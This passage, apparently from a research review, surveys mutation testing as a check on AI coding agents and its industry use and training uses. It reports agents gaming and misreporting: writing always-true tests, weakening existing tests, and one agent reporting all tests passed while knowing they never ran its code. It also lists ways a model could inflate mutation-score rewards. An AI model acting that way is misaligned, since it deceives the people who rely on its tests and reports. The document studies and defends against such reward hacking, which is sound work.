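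Correctness tests missed even more hacks in another audit, of solutions to the GSO benchmark. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that a language-model judge classed 30% of solutions as hacks, and that 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed the benchmark's tests.

Neither of these comparisons covers tests that agents wrote for themselves. The table shows what each method could reveal about the scikit-learn test:

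| Method | What it examines | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Per-test kill count | the test's results on altered code | the test notices almost nothing |
| Hidden tests | the solution's results | nothing about the test |
| Record of test-file edits | which test files changed | the agent added a test |
| Judge with the final files | the text of the test | the assertion is always true |
| Judge with the transcript | each step the agent took | whether a stricter version failed first |

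A judge that reads the final files could identify this test as easily as a kill count could, and with much less computation. A kill count is more useful when the fault is hard to see in the text, as when a mock replaces the function under test several files away. It is also unaffected by reassuring comments that might mislead the judge.

### What a kill count can add

If a test is vacuous, its kill count says nothing about whether the agent made a mistake or cheated. Bayes' rule shows why:

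odds of a hack after seeing no kills = odds before × (chance of no kills if a hack ÷ chance of no kills if a slip)

An assertion that is always true kills almost no mutants, whether the agent wrote it to cheat or by mistake. A low mutation score is therefore almost certain in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds that the agent meant to cheat. People also write vacuous tests about as often as agents do, usually without any reward for a passing suite.

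A kill count can still help an investigator decide which parts of a long transcript to read, and it can show whether an agent weakened an existing test. Suppose a test required `shipping_fee(20) == 5` and the agent changed it to `shipping_fee(20) is not None`. Both versions pass on the code from before the agent's change, so an investigator can run both on mutants of that code. The old version kills a mutant that returns 6 and the new version doesn't, which proves that the test became weaker.

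This comparison doesn't work if the agent replaced the 5 with a 7, because the new test fails on the old code. The agent may have correctly updated the test to match a new price, or it may have changed the test so that its own buggy code would pass. *FrogNano* reports about five such borderline cases, in which the new expected value was as strict as the old one but matched the agent's fix instead of the reference fix. The paper notes that these may be incorrect fixes rather than manipulation.

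Sometimes an investigator needs both the kill count and the transcript. In another run that Luo and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 changed Ansible, a tool for managing servers, and a test failed on the new code. The tests passed only when Python loaded an older installed copy of Ansible. If an investigator had planted mutants in the new code and run the tests the way the agent did, every mutant would have survived, because the tests never ran that code. Only the transcript shows that the agent knew this, decided "we're good" and reported that all tests passed.

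## Mutation testing in use at software companies

Software companies mostly use mutants to find weak tests rather than to judge whoever wrote the tests. Someone has to decide what to do about each result, so mutation testing takes staff time as well as computation. Several companies have published accounts of how their own teams use mutation testing. These accounts are useful as reports of practice, but few include a comparison group, and the companies chose what to publish.

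### How Google gets from 820 mutants to seven

Google has about two billion lines of code and handles about 60,000 code changes a day, so it cannot run every mutant of everything. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, describe a system that runs when a developer sends a change to colleagues for review. It narrows down the mutants in five steps:

1. It considers only lines that the change added or modified.
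2. It skips lines that no test runs. Mutants there would certainly survive, and a separate coverage report already points out those lines.
3. It skips "arid" code, where a test would not be worth writing.
4. It makes at most one mutant in each remaining line.
5. It shows the developer a random selection of the survivors, limited to seven times the number of files in the change.

Much of the work went into the third step. One mutant might change `bytes/time` to `bytes+time` in a log message. Another might change the space reserved for a new list from 64 items to 16. A test could kill either mutant, but it would fail whenever somebody reworded the message or tuned the number, without ever catching a mistake that mattered.

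When Google first showed mutants to its developers, the developers classed 85% as unproductive, meaning that the mutant was equivalent or that a test for it would not improve the suite. The team then wrote rules to skip logging, timing and configuration code, which seem to have raised the share of productive mutants from about 15% to 80%. The team now has more than a hundred rules, and the share has reached 89%. Some rules are crude, such as one that skips any call to a function whose name starts with "log", but when the team checked 100 pieces of code that this rule had skipped, it had been right to skip 99 of them.

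In a sample of 5,000 changes, the usual method would have generated a median of 820 mutants per change. Allowing only one mutant per line reduced the median to 77, and skipping arid code reduced that to 7.

The 89% productive share is less reliable than it looks because it counts only mutants that developers gave feedback on. Each mutant appears as a comment beside the code, with a "Please fix" link and a "Not useful" link. Developers clicked a link on only 66,798 of the 2.1 million mutants they saw, or about 3%, so their opinion of the rest is unknown.

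Google does not calculate a mutation score. Petrović and colleagues found that keeping the score up to date took too many resources and that developers could not tell from it what to do next. Developers there can ignore a surviving mutant unless a human reviewer insists on a fix.

### Whether developers wrote more and better tests

The same team studied the effects of mutation testing over six years in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), analysing nearly 15 million mutants in about 447,000 files. For comparison, they sampled files from projects where developers saw only line coverage. They measured a file's exposure by how many times its developers had already seen mutants in it, or coverage results in the comparison group. They measured the amount of testing by the number of separate blocks of test code that each change edited.

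The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed alongside it (rank correlation 0.9, compared with −0.24 for coverage). During a single review, the median code change gained one block of test edits if the developer saw mutants and none if they saw only coverage.

The tests also seemed to get stronger. New mutants became less likely to survive as a file's exposure rose (correlation of −0.50), and reviewers asked for fixes to a smaller share of them. If developers had written tests only for the mutants they were shown, later mutants should have survived about as often as before.

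This study is the best evidence that showing people mutants changes how they test, but it was not randomised. Projects chose whether to use mutation testing, and teams that opted in may already have cared more about tests. Petrović and colleagues ruled out some other explanations, such as larger changes or an effort to raise coverage. The result on quality is weaker than the one on quantity because the coverage projects had no mutants and so could not serve as a comparison group. During those years, Google was also adding rules to skip mutants that developers found useless. Such mutants often survive, so the rules alone could have lowered the survival rate.

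### Would the mutants have pointed to real bugs?

The team also collected 1,502 bugs that Google's developers had marked as high priority and then fixed. They counted a bug as coupled to a mutant if the mutant survived the tests on the faulty code and the tests that came with the fix killed it on the corrected code. By this measure, 1,043 of the bugs (about 70%) had at least one coupled mutant.

Google's figure is close to the 73% that Just and colleagues found, and Google's method is more realistic in one respect. Its mutants had to exist in both the faulty and the corrected code, so a tool could have shown them before anyone knew about the bug.

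The experiment still relied partly on hindsight, because it mutated the lines that the fix later changed. It also tried every mutant in each line instead of one, but this probably matters little, because in more than 90% of lines with several mutants, either all of them survived or none did. A developer who saw a surviving mutant would also have had to write a test with the right expected value to catch the bug.

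Petrović and colleagues read 50 of the uncoupled bugs. For 23 of them, no obvious mutation operator would have helped. Some of these involved subtle configuration changes, and others came from mistakes in a higher-level specification. They conclude that mutants help to check whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the correct algorithm.

### Meta's ACH: from a worry to a test

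Google's developers have to write the missing tests themselves. Facebook, now Meta, tried something similar and interviewed 26 developers about it. According to *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), most had not heard of mutation testing before. Several said they had since written a test that would catch the mutant, and one warned that adding tests early, while code was changing fast, could leave developers with too many failing tests.

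Meta's later system, ACH, writes both the mutants and the tests, so engineers see only finished tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* describes its use for privacy. Suppose a past bug had shown people's posts to users they had blocked:

1. Somebody describes the concern in ordinary language or supplies the old bug.
2. A language model reads a class and its existing tests, and writes a version of the class with a similar bug, such as a missing check for blocked users.
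3. ACH keeps this mutant only if it compiles and passes all the existing tests, which means that nothing currently catches the bug.
4. A second prompt asks the model whether the mutant is equivalent to the original. (It was often wrong until Meta added some simple filters.)
5. A third prompt asks for a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. ACH runs the test on both versions and discards it if it doesn't.

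In late 2024 Meta ran ACH on Android code from seven groups of products, including WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, using the model Llama 3.1 70B:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes examined | 10,795 |
| Mutants written | 31,677 |
| Mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Mutants judged not equivalent | 4,660 |
| Tests that killed a mutant | 571 |

ACH found a test for only about one in eight of the mutants it classified as killable, so most of the effort was wasted, though this was computation rather than people's time. The remaining tests caught bugs that no earlier test did. Nearly half of them (277) added no line coverage, so a tool that selected tests only for coverage would have discarded them.

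At organised events, engineers from WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the 571 tests and accepted 140 (73%). The Messenger engineers accepted 90 of 100, and the WhatsApp engineers accepted 50 of 91. Meta's researchers suggest that this difference reflects the teams' different cultures.

ACH was meant to generate tests related to privacy, but the engineers thought only 36% of its tests were definitely or possibly related to privacy, and 37% were definitely unrelated. They tended to accept a test if it covered new and non-trivial code or an awkward special case, and to reject it if it covered only trivial code or used outdated functions, even if it killed a mutant. During an earlier trial, some had calculated the added coverage by hand and asked for ACH to report it.

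Acceptance also doesn't show that a test later caught a bug, or that its expected values were right. ACH discards any test that fails on the existing class, so the Regression Only Trap described earlier applies to ACH too.

### Hardening tests and catching tests

All of ACH's tests are hardening tests, which pass on the current code and protect it against later mistakes. A catching test is instead meant to fail on a newly proposed change, so it cannot join the permanent suite along with that change. Either the developer fixes the code or the test is discarded.

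Meta concentrates on catching regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. A "weak catch" is a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one. It becomes a "strong catch" if the new behaviour is a bug. Most weak catches are false alarms, because changes are usually meant to alter the program's behaviour.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of getting weak catches. The simplest was to keep tests that had failed by accident while ACH was generating hardening tests. The second was to write hardening tests for the old version and run them on the new one. The third treated the whole change as a mutant of the old code and asked a model for a test that would kill it. In the fourth, a model inferred what the change was for and how it could go wrong, planted those mistakes in the old code as mutants,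 and wrote tests to kill them. Meta then ran these tests on the real change.

| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental failures | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | not reported |
| Hardening tests, any that pass on the old code | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Hardening tests that add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | about 1% | not reported |
| Hardening tests from ACH's mutants | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
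| Change treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Mutants based on the change's purpose | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Together, the last two methods produced weak catches in 3.8% of their tests, about four times the rate of the two stricter kinds of hardening test but less than twice the rate of the loosest kind. Becker and colleagues summarise this as a fourfold improvement over hardening tests. The fourfold figure counts only weak catches, nearly all of which were false alarms, but InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) presents it as an increase in bugs found.

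The number of confirmed bugs is much smaller. Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, Meta's researchers contacted 41 engineers about weak catches that looked promising. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. (One passage gives seven, but the reported rate of 19.5% matches eight.) Meta had chosen risky changes to test, which may explain why half of the bugs were serious. Eight bugs are too few for a reliable rate, and there was no comparison to show how many of them ordinary testing or review would have caught.

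To save engineers' time, Meta left test code out of its first message to them. It described the change in behaviour, for instance that an expression used to be true and was now false, and asked whether this was expected. Engineers reported that dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. Before contacting engineers, Meta's own staff had to sort through the weak catches, and they read 600 of them by hand. Using language models to discard the least likely candidates cut this work by about 70%. Becker and colleagues believe that this filtering lost no real bugs, although they have no proof.

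Harman and colleagues point out that a catching test only has to be ready before the first human reviewer looks at the change, and they consider eight hours a realistic limit.

Meta (2026) presents catching tests as a response to coding agents, which make software change faster than people can maintain tests for it. Catching tests have an advantage over an agent's own tests, because someone who knows the purpose of the change judges the new behaviour. But a regression test can reveal a bug only where the old behaviour was right. In the earlier example, where an agent added free delivery to a shop that had charged everyone 5, a test from the old version would fail for an order of 80, and the developer would say the change was intended. For an order of exactly 50, where the bug is, both versions charge 5, so the test would pass.

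### Merge gates and a target for the agent

Some teams prefer a number to a list of suggestions. They can require a minimum mutation score in a merge gate, an automatic rule that keeps a pull request out of the main code until it passes a check.

Several teams at Atlassian use an agent to work towards a mutation score of at least 80%. Atlassian (2026) traces the practice to an engineer who spent a few hours in early 2025 improving one class's score by hand. That September, the engineer asked whether the company's agent, Rovo Dev, could read a mutation report and write the missing tests. The experiment became an assistant that other teams now use.

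A guide from Atlassian demonstrates mutation testing on a small Java method that adds two numbers. The mutation tool Pitest makes two mutants of the method, and the finished tests kill both. These tests include checks that 299 + 1 = 300 and 3 + 1 = 4. The guide's mutation score includes mutants that no test covers.

Addition is an unusually safe example because the agent can produce the right answers without looking at the code. For a company's own pricing rules, it might copy the expected values from the program. Atlassian's account shows that an agent can raise a mutation score to a target and that teams find this convenient, but it isn't evidence of how many of the new tests have the right expected values.

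### Trail of Bits' tools for agents

Trail of Bits, a security company that audits software, uses mutants to decide where a person should look. Its *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) announced two mutation tools designed for use by agents. One, mewt, handles general-purpose languages such as Rust, Go and JavaScript, and the other, MuTON, handles languages for the TON blockchain.

The announcement gives the example of Arkis, a financial protocol that runs on a blockchain. Mutation testing led to the discovery of a serious vulnerability that coverage measurements had not revealed and that would have let attackers drain funds. A surviving mutant gives an auditor a line to read closely, though it doesn't identify a vulnerability by itself.

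This is one success that a company selling audits chose to describe, and the company doesn't report how many survivors revealed nothing useful. Its other tools suggest that there are many. Trail of Bits' *mutation-testing*, a set of instructions that an agent can load, helps the agent choose which code to mutate and how long to wait for each run. Another set, *genotoxic*, has the agent sort the survivors into false positives, missing unit tests, and functions that would be better tested with large numbers of generated inputs. It also runs a tool that deletes statements from the tests to find statements that make no difference.

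### The cost in people's time

Petrović and colleagues estimate that a developer needs several minutes to deal with one mutant. A typical change at Google has 820 possible mutants. If one in eight survived, as happens with the mutants Google does make, and developers were shown every survivor, they would have about 100 to read for one change, which would take five hours at three minutes each. Even with all the filters, one change in a hundred has 43 or more survivors, so Google also limits how many it shows.

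Mutation testing can also lead developers to write poor tests just to kill a mutant. Petrović and colleagues looked for such tests at Google and found no sign of a problem. They argue that reviewers would reject them, that the tests they had read over the years looked normal, and that developers' tests usually killed other mutants in the same line too. The last argument is the strongest, but none of this is a systematic check of the tests. They also mention that code authors and reviewers often refuse to write a test for a mutant because the test would be useless or harmful.

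Google's developers can refuse because nothing depends on the score. Suppose an agent has to reach 80%. Its change has 40 mutants, of which 30 are useful and ten are in log messages and reserved list sizes. Its tests kill 28 of the useful mutants and none of the others, for a score of 70%. The agent needs four more kills to pass, but only two useful mutants are left. At least two kills must therefore come from tests that require a log message to have exact wording or a list to have an exact reserved size. Those tests would make the suite worse, and people would have to maintain them.

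Filtering out arid code first, as Google does, would avoid this problem. But Google's rules came from years of developers' complaints about its code, and another company would need to write its own rules. The alternative is to let somebody excuse individual mutants. An agent that has to pass the gate shouldn't do that, for the same reason that it shouldn't decide which mutants are equivalent. A person would have to do it instead, which brings back much of the reading that the agent was supposed to save.

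## Mutation scores as a grade or a training reward

Requiring a minimum mutation score to merge a change influences an agent only while it works on that change. A training reward based on the score alters the model, so it affects every test the model writes afterwards.

The usual method is to have a model write several test suites for the same program, give each suite a reward, and adjust the model so that it writes more suites like the better ones. The two main systems that do this with mutants both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which in its simplest form compares each suite with its group:

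advantage of a suite = its reward − average reward of the group

If four suites have mutation scores of 40%, 60%, 60% and 80%, training pushes the model towards the last suite, which is 20 points above the mean, and away from the first, which is 20 points below it. The middle two have no effect. Every test in a suite gets the same credit, so a vacuous test in the best suite also becomes more likely.

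### Credit only for new kills

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, avoid this by scoring each test separately. Their model reads a short Python task with a correct solution and writes tests one after another. A tool makes mutants of the solution, and a test earns credit only for mutants that no earlier test in the suite has killed:

| Result of the test | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails on the correct solution | −1 |
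| Passes but kills no new mutant | −0.5 × e^(t/10), where t is the test's position |
| Passes and kills new mutants | 3 × new kills + 0.05 × quality |

New kills can count for more if the mutated code is complex. The quality term is higher for strict assertions, such as exact comparisons, and has a cap so that the model can't earn more by stacking up assertions. (These coefficients come from the paper's list of settings. Its pseudocode has a penalty of −10 for a failing test and a smaller credit per kill.)

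Suppose a program has five mutants, A to E, and the model writes four tests. Leaving out the quality term, the rewards are:

| Test | Mutants it kills | New kills | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 4 | +12 |
| 2 | C, D, E | 1 | +3 |
| 3 | A, B | 0 | −0.67 |
| 4 | none | 0 | −0.75 |

The third test is redundant and the fourth may be vacuous, but the reward does not distinguish between these faults. The fourth test loses more only because it comes later.

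The four rewards add up to 13.6, which Zhu and colleagues divide by the square root of the number of tests to get 6.8. Dropping the last two tests raises the result to 10.6, as intended. But dropping the second test as well raises it to 12, even though mutant E then survives. A second test raises the result only if it kills more than 41% as many new mutants as the first did, which discourages tests for the hard mutants that the method is meant to reach. The effect may be small in practice, because the trained model still wrote five or six tests per task and the pseudocode leaves out the division.

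The researchers started from CodeRM-8B, a model already trained to write tests but without a mutation reward:

| Benchmark | Mutants killed before | Mutants killed after | Valid tests before | Valid tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 45.5% | 74.0% | 70.6% | 74.9% |
| MBPP+ | 61.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% | 77.5% |
| DS-1000 | 49.1% | 57.9% | 62.5% | 68.1% |

The trained model also wrote about a fifth fewer tests, and it killed more mutants than the larger general model Qwen3-14B on all three benchmarks. When the researchers gave credit for old kills as well as new ones, the HumanEval+ score fell to 65.1%. Without the redundancy penalty, the average suite grew from 6 tests to 14.

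One HumanEval+ function checks whether rotating a list can put it in order, and one mutant of it skips rotations by one place. CodeRM-8B's tests used only lists that needed a longer rotation or none, so the mutant survived. The trained model wrote a test with `[2, 1]`, which needs a rotation by one place, and this killed the mutant.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the more practical task of picking a correct program from ten candidates. They generated test suites from several of the candidates and chose the candidate that passed the most suites. MIST-RL's tests led to a correct program for 48.8% of the HumanEval+ tasks and CodeRM-8B's for 45.7%, a difference of five tasks out of 164. With 20 candidates, the difference was two tasks. A 28-point rise in mutation score therefore did little to improve the choice of program. One likely reason is that many candidates were wrong, and a suite written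 from a wrong program can contain the same mistakes however many mutants the suite kills.

### Credit for short suites

Writing one test at a time requires many calls to the model, and the model can go on adding tests for as long as each one kills something. Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, instead have the model write the whole suite at once, again with a correct program in front of it. The basic reward is:

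quality = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the correct program + 0.8 × mutation score

They gave coverage no weight, because a model could then earn reward with assertions like `f(x) is not None`.

They added two things to this reward. The first is credit for individual tests. Suppose a suite has three valid tests and is run against 100 mutants. The first test kills 40, the second kills another 2, and the third kills no new ones. Their shares are 0.40, 0.02 and 0, which average 0.14. Subtracting the average from each share and halving the result gives +0.13, −0.06 and −0.07. Training applies each number only to the text of that test, so it reinforces the first test and discourages the other two.

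The second addition is a bonus for short suites. A suite in a group of eight gets 0.15 unless another suite beats it on quality or number of tests without being worse on the other. Suites with fewer tests get up to 0.15 more. The paper states that a suite which gives up quality to be shorter earns nothing, but under its formula such a suite can still earn the bonus, because a longer suite can never rule out a shorter one. Suppose only two suites qualify for the first 0.15, one with a single test and a quality of 0.5, the other with three tests and a quality of 0.6. If the shorter suite gets the full extra 0.15 and the longer one gets none of it, their totals are 0.80 and 0.75, so the lower-quality suite scores higher.

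Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 10,500 Python functions. They compared it with the untrained model, with a model trained only on the basic quality reward, and with their own version of MIST-RL on the same base model. The table shows the share of faults that the first five tests of each suite caught:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Basic reward | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
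| UnLeakedTestBench | 14.5% | 18.9% | 31.3% | 49.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 69.1% | 69.2% | 74.5% | 81.6% |
| MBPP+ | 58.5% | 57.9% | 64.0% | 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 11.6% | 10.0% | 32.4% | 44.6% |
| TestGenEval-Lite | 16.6% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 23.1% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the basic reward barely changed the results or made them slightly worse, even though it already included the mutation score. Most of the gain came from how the other two methods assigned credit.

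The largest gains partly reflect an increase in valid tests, meaning tests that pass on the correct program. On UnLeakedTestBench, the share of valid tests rose from 28% before training to 69% after. On HumanEval+, where 86% were already valid before training, the gain was 12.5 points, which is probably a better estimate of how much stricter the tests became. No model in the comparison was trained to write valid tests without also being rewarded for killing mutants, so the effects of validity and strictness are hard to separate.

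The CodeContests result is the most encouraging because its faults are wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests, not mutants. Ockhamareto and MIST-RL had similar shares of valid tests on CodeContests (61.5% and 64.1%), so validity can't explain the 12-point difference between them.

Counting only the first five tests favors Ockhamareto, though. The other models wrote 12 to 16 tests per task on UnLeakedTestBench, and the scoring ignored most of them. Ockhamareto usually wrote three and never more than six. In a separate analysis of 100 functions, Huang and colleagues found that tests beyond the third added little for the typical function, but three functions needed 12 or more, so a model that stops at six would leave gaps in testing those three.

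### Training test writers against code writers

An alternative is to replace the mutants with a second model's mistakes. UTRL, a 2025 system summarised in *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026), trains one model to write tests that catch another model's bugs, while the other learns to write code that passes them. Because a model actually made these bugs, there is less doubt about whether they are realistic than there is with mutants. They should also get harder to catch as the code writer improves. A small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1.

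When a test fails on the other model's program, either the test or the program could be wrong. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), UTRL therefore rewards tests separately for being valid and for telling programs apart. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that UTRL still relies on a reference program during training. *ATGen* (2025), a similar system, counts an attack on a buggy program only after checking the test's expected output against a correct solution. CURE trains both models without reference code, but it uses trusted tests to label the generated programs, so the correct answers still come from outside the two models.

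Some systems try to work without a trusted answer. *ZeroCoder* (2026) runs many generated programs against many generated tests and rewards both the model that writes programs and the model that writes tests according to which programs and tests agree. This works if correct programs are common enough to form the consensus. If most of the programs wrongly charged for delivery on an order of exactly 50, a test that required the charge would earn the reward.

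*EvolveCoder* (2026) requires tests that at least one program passes and at least one fails, which rules out vacuous tests without any mutants. It also removes tests that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, since such tests are probably wrong. But this would also remove a correct test of a case that nearly every program gets wrong, which would be the most valuable test in the suite. The test writer in *ACE* (2026) supplies only inputs, so it can't assert a wrong output, but it also doesn't learn to work out the correct one. According to *Code-A1* (2026), another common substitute is to check tests against a stronger model's solution, which works as long as that solution is correct.

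### Why the reward needs a correct program

TestSuiteBench discards tests that fail on the correct program, and a training reward has to exclude their kills too. Otherwise, a suite containing only `assert False` would earn 0.8 out of 1 under Ockhamareto's basic formula.

*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest rule, giving the whole suite a zero if any test fails on the correct program. Its agent writes tests before the code and then revises both, and the paper measures the quality of the tests with 20 mutants of the correct program. The rule is safe, but it penalizes long suites. If each test has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a suite of ten has only a 60% chance of avoiding an automatic zero. The paper uses the rule only for evaluation. As a training reward, it would encourage agents to write a few very safe tests, so TestSuiteBench's rule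 of dropping only the invalid tests seems better for training.

In *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes mutants that the current tests miss, and another writes tests to kill them. The system trains neither agent. To handle invalid tests, it counts a mutant as killed only if some test fails on the mutant and passes on the original. It keeps tests that fail on the original because they may reveal a bug, but doesn't count them towards kills.

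If the mutants come from the agent's own code, all these rules reward anchored tests. In the delivery example, with MIST-RL's listed coefficients, the wrong test, `fee(50) == 5`, would earn about +3 as the last test in the suite, while the right test, `fee(50) == 0`, would earn −1. Training on such rewards would teach a model to write tests that copy its program's answers.

Training on correct programs doesn't entirely remove this problem. MIST-RL and Ockhamareto both show the model the correct code while it writes the tests, so reading the expected value from the code always works during training. The models may rely on this even more after training, when the code they see could be wrong. Neither study tested this directly. It would be safer to show the model only a description during training and keep the correct program for the grader.

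### How a score can rise without better checking

Even with a correct program, a model can raise its mutation score in ways that don't make its tests more useful:

- **Asserting incidental output.** A test that compares a program's entire printed output kills any mutant that changes a character of it, including the kind of log-message mutant that Google filters out.
- **Testing internals.** A test can call private helper functions or check each intermediate value. This kills mutants whose effects never reach a user, and the test breaks when somebody reorganises the code.
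- **Writing easily tested code.** An agent that also writes the program can choose what there is to mutate. If its tests kill 20 of 40 mutants, adding simple helper functions with 60 mutants, all of them killed, raises the score from 50% to 80%. It can also move rules into a data file that the tool doesn't mutate.
- **Failing at random.** Suppose each of ten tests fails 10% of the time for no reason. The suite has a 35% chance of passing on the correct program, and if it passes, it then "kills" about 65% of the mutants by luck. In a group of eight such suites, about three would get through and earn a high reward.

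Running the tests on the correct program several times, as TestSuiteBench does, would catch most tests of the last kind. The others are harder to detect because they are valid tests and do fail on the mutants. The damage would appear later, when harmless changes to the code broke the tests.

Neither MIST-RL nor Ockhamareto reports a training run in which a model learned any of these tricks. This is weak evidence that models wouldn't learn them, because neither paper reports looking for them systematically. The models in both studies also wrote tests for fixed, mostly short programs, so they had no chance to write code that was easy to test. Zhu and colleagues expected one trick, adding many assertions, and capped the quality term to prevent it.

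The closest thing to a warning is a fall in validity, the share of tests that pass on the correct program. It fell from 77.1% to 62.5% when Huang and colleagues increased the weight on credit for individual tests from 0 to 0.75. At least at the highest weight, some of the fall came from suites that didn't run at all. Validity was also lower for the trained 27B model than for the trained 4B model (60.1% against 68.8%), although the larger model killed more mutants (61.0% against 49.9%).

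Under the basic reward, a model can increase its score by including a wrong test if doing so kills enough additional mutants. In a suite of three tests, one wrong test lowers the reward by 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.07, and killing another 10% of the mutants raises it by 0.08. Somebody using the model without a correct program would have to find the wrong tests by hand, although this isn't gaming in the usual sense.

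### What it costs to run

Training grades tens of thousands of suites, each against many mutants. Pasternak and colleagues used up to 120 mutants per project, and Claude Code's suites took an average of 3.24 seconds to run. Training for *FrogNano*, which rewarded code and not tests, used 256 attempts per update and 200 updates per round. Combining these figures gives a rough cost for training an agent on whole projects:

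| Stage | Calculation | Test time, one run after another |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 120 × 3.24 seconds | 389 seconds |
| One update | 256 attempts | about 28 hours |
| One round | 200 updates | about 5,500 hours |

Running each suite once, without mutants, would take 46 hours per round. Running them with mutants would take 5,500 hours, or about 43 on 128 machines in parallel, which a large laboratory could manage. But *FrogNano* had five rounds, and the estimate leaves out the time to compile each mutant in languages such as C++ and Rust. The estimate also depends on which agent writes the tests. Codex's smaller suites took 0.81 seconds, which would reduce a round to about 1,400 hours.

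There are several ways to reduce the cost:

- **Stop at the first failure.** If a suite kills 96 of 120 mutants and the first failure comes halfway through on average, the work falls from 120 full runs to the equivalent of 72. This loses the full per-test kill counts, although Ockhamareto needs to know only which test killed each mutant first.
- **Run only the tests that reach the mutant.** If a typical line runs in a tenth of the tests, this saves about 90% of the time, after one extra run to record coverage.
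- **Sample fewer mutants.** Using 20 instead of 120 cuts the cost to a sixth. For a score near 80%, the margin of error grows from about 7 percentage points to about 18. This matters less within a training group, where every suite can face the same 20 mutants.
- **Skip mutants that are already dead.** MIST-RL runs each new test only on mutants that survived the earlier ones.
- **Make the mutants in advance.** This cut Ockhamareto's grading time from about 110 seconds per attempt to about one. It works only if the program is fixed, so an agent that writes its own code would need new mutants for every attempt.

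Ockhamareto's 4B model trained on small functions in about 18 hours on eight A100 processors, with 240 updates of 256 suites each. Running tests and mutants still took about 60% of that time.

### Predicting the score instead

Bruches and colleagues built RM -RF to evaluate new tests without running any code. A language model reads the source code, the existing tests and one new test, and predicts whether the new test will run successfully, raise coverage and kill more mutants. They trained it on about 22,000 examples in Java, Python and Go, labelled by running the tests. Their largest model made all its predictions in under three hours, whereas building and running everything took several days.

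The best model had an average F1 score of 0.69 across the three questions, but only 0.63 on whether a test would kill more mutants. Without the extra training, the same model scored 0.56 on that question. On newer projects, its F1 score on the mutant question ranged from 0.58 in Go to 0.71 in Java.

RM-RF's overall averages can look more accurate than the predictions behind them. It predicted that 33% of the tests written by GPT-5 would be useful, meaning that they ran and raised either coverage or the mutation score, and the true figure was 36%. But it underestimated the figure for Go (41%, against a true 67%) and overestimated it for Java (27%, against a true 7%), and these errors largely cancelled out in the average.

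Bruches and colleagues have not yet used RM -RF in training. Using it that way would have a further weakness, because the model would learn to write whatever tests the predictor overrates. A sensible compromise might be to use RM -RF to discard the least promising tests, run the rest against mutants, and regularly check the discarded ones.

### Using mutants to build a stricter exam

Mutants can be used to strengthen the tests that grade an agent's code before the agent is run. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. A language model first wrote extra tests for each issue, including tests for relevant lines that had not run. The system then generated mutants, which were fixes meant to be wrong that still passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each mutant was relevant and whether it was equivalent to the official fix. Finally, the system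 wrote tests to reject the wrong fixes, and loosened any test that rejected an equivalent one.

The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests. The fixes came from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. Of these fixes, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

Mutants account for only part of the improvement. The first set of extra tests already rejected at least one fix on 190 of the 500 issues. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this to 198, and using mutants raised it to 251.

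Stricter tests can also reject correct fixes. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 issues by hand and found 53 where the new tests required details specific to the official fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the main results. Even without those 53 issues, the new tests would still have rejected 1,683 fixes.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django issue asked for a change in how the software passes a database password to another program. The official fix converts the password to text first, and 25 fixes that didn't do this failed a new test with a non-text password. The original tests had used only text passwords. Those 25 fixes were wrong only if the agents should have expected a non-text password, and the researchers' summary of the issue doesn't mention one.

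The researchers put the cost of using mutants this way at just $4.98 per strengthened issue, or about $1,250 in total. The finished tests need to run only once per attempt. The researchers also suggest using such tests in training. An agent rewarded for passing them has no reason to inflate the mutation score of its own tests, because that score doesn't affect its reward.

### A flag for review or a pass mark

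Grading an agent's own tests is a different task, and a pass mark works poorly for it. With a pass mark of 75%, the average Claude Code suite in the study by Pasternak and colleagues would pass and the average Codex suite would fail. This would reasonably reward the more thorough suite, but it would do nothing about the vacuous tests in it, and Claude Code wrote the larger share of those.

Flagging individual tests would give someone a list of those tests to read. It can also be much faster. If a tool stubs every function at once, it can find the tests that still pass with one extra run of the suite. That takes about three seconds for Claude Code's suite, compared with 389 seconds for 120 mutants. The tool could then run mutants only for the flagged tests, to clear any it had flagged wrongly.

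The flag works best if nothing automatic depends on it. An agent that loses reward for every flagged test can remove the flag by running the code and asserting whatever it outputs. That would replace a test that checks nothing with one that may expect buggy output, and a reviewer would find the new test harder to spot.
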